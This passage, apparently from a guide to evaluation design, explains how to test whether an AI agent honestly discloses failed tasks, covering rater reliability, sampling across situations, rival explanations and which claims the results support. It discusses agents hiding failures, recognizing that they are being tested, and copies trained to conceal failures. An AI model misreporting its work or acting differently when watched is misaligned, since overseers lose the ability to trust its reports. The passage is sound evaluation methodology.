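The tester then needs situations in which the agent is bound to fail and will have evidence of it. For example, a file it needs may be missing, a program may be unable to pass its checks, or the agent may lack access to a database. Some tasks should put pressure on the agent, such as by mentioning a deadline, and others should not. The test should also include tasks the agent can complete, since an agent that always reports failure would otherwise get full marks. People should try every task first. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an evaluation in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

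**Reliability.** Two people read each report and the record behind it, and decide whether the agent disclosed the failure. Simple agreement can mislead, so the tester uses Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose the raters disagree about 6 per cent of reports. If 20 per cent of reports hide a failure, the disagreement expected by chance is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and alpha is 1 − 0.06/0.32 = 0.81. If only 5 per cent hide one, the disagreement expected by chance is 0.095, and alpha drops to 0.37, although the raters agree just as often. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scores and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may release a system. These minimums are conventions, but the second alpha is below both.

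The choice of situations matters as much as the raters. Suppose the agent discloses 80 per cent of failures overall, but its rate varies across situations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

| Trials | Standard error of the 80% |
|---|---|
| 40 situations, 25 runs each | 4.8 points |
| 200 situations, 5 runs each | 2.3 points |
| Wrongly treating all 1,000 runs as independent | 1.3 points |

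The tester learns much more from new situations than from running a few situations many times, though exact repetition is easy. She should also reword the instructions and change the scaffold, to see whether the 80 per cent figure changes.

**Rival explanations.** *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) warns that a test of sycophancy should not merely measure politeness. A score on an honesty test could likewise reflect something other than honesty.

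| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent didn't notice the failure | Copy the conversation just before the report and ask the copy whether the task succeeded |
| It is wordy and mentions everything | Compare reports of the same length, and count false alarms on tasks it completed |
| It had orders to be brief | Repeat the tasks with no limit on length |
| Raters trust a confident tone | Have someone rewrite the reports in a neutral style before rating |
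| It recognized the test | Change whether it believes the task is real, and keep the task the same |

The first check, questioning a copy of the agent, is impossible with people. If the copy says the task failed but the original reported success, the original probably knew about the failure. However, the question may have prompted the copy to look at the record again and notice something the original had missed. Given Contreras's results, the tester should not replace any of these checks by asking the agent how honest it is. She also should not rely on AI raters alone, because on one of Contreras's five traits, models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. As a last check, she can run the test on copies trained to hide failures.

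**Permitted claims.** Suppose the agent discloses 80 per cent of failures in 200 situations and the checks turn up no better explanation.

| Claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| With these instructions and tools, it discloses about 75 to 85% of known failures in tasks like these | None |
| It discloses failures about as often in customers' work | An audit of a random sample of real jobs |
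| It is more honest than a rival's agent | The same test on both, and agreement with other measures of honesty |
| It would never hide a serious failure | No test of this size could supply it |

The company can publish the first claim if it names the version, the instructions and the date. If it then trains the next version on the same 200 situations, a higher score may mean only that the agent has learned to admit failures of those kinds, so the tester will have to write new situations.
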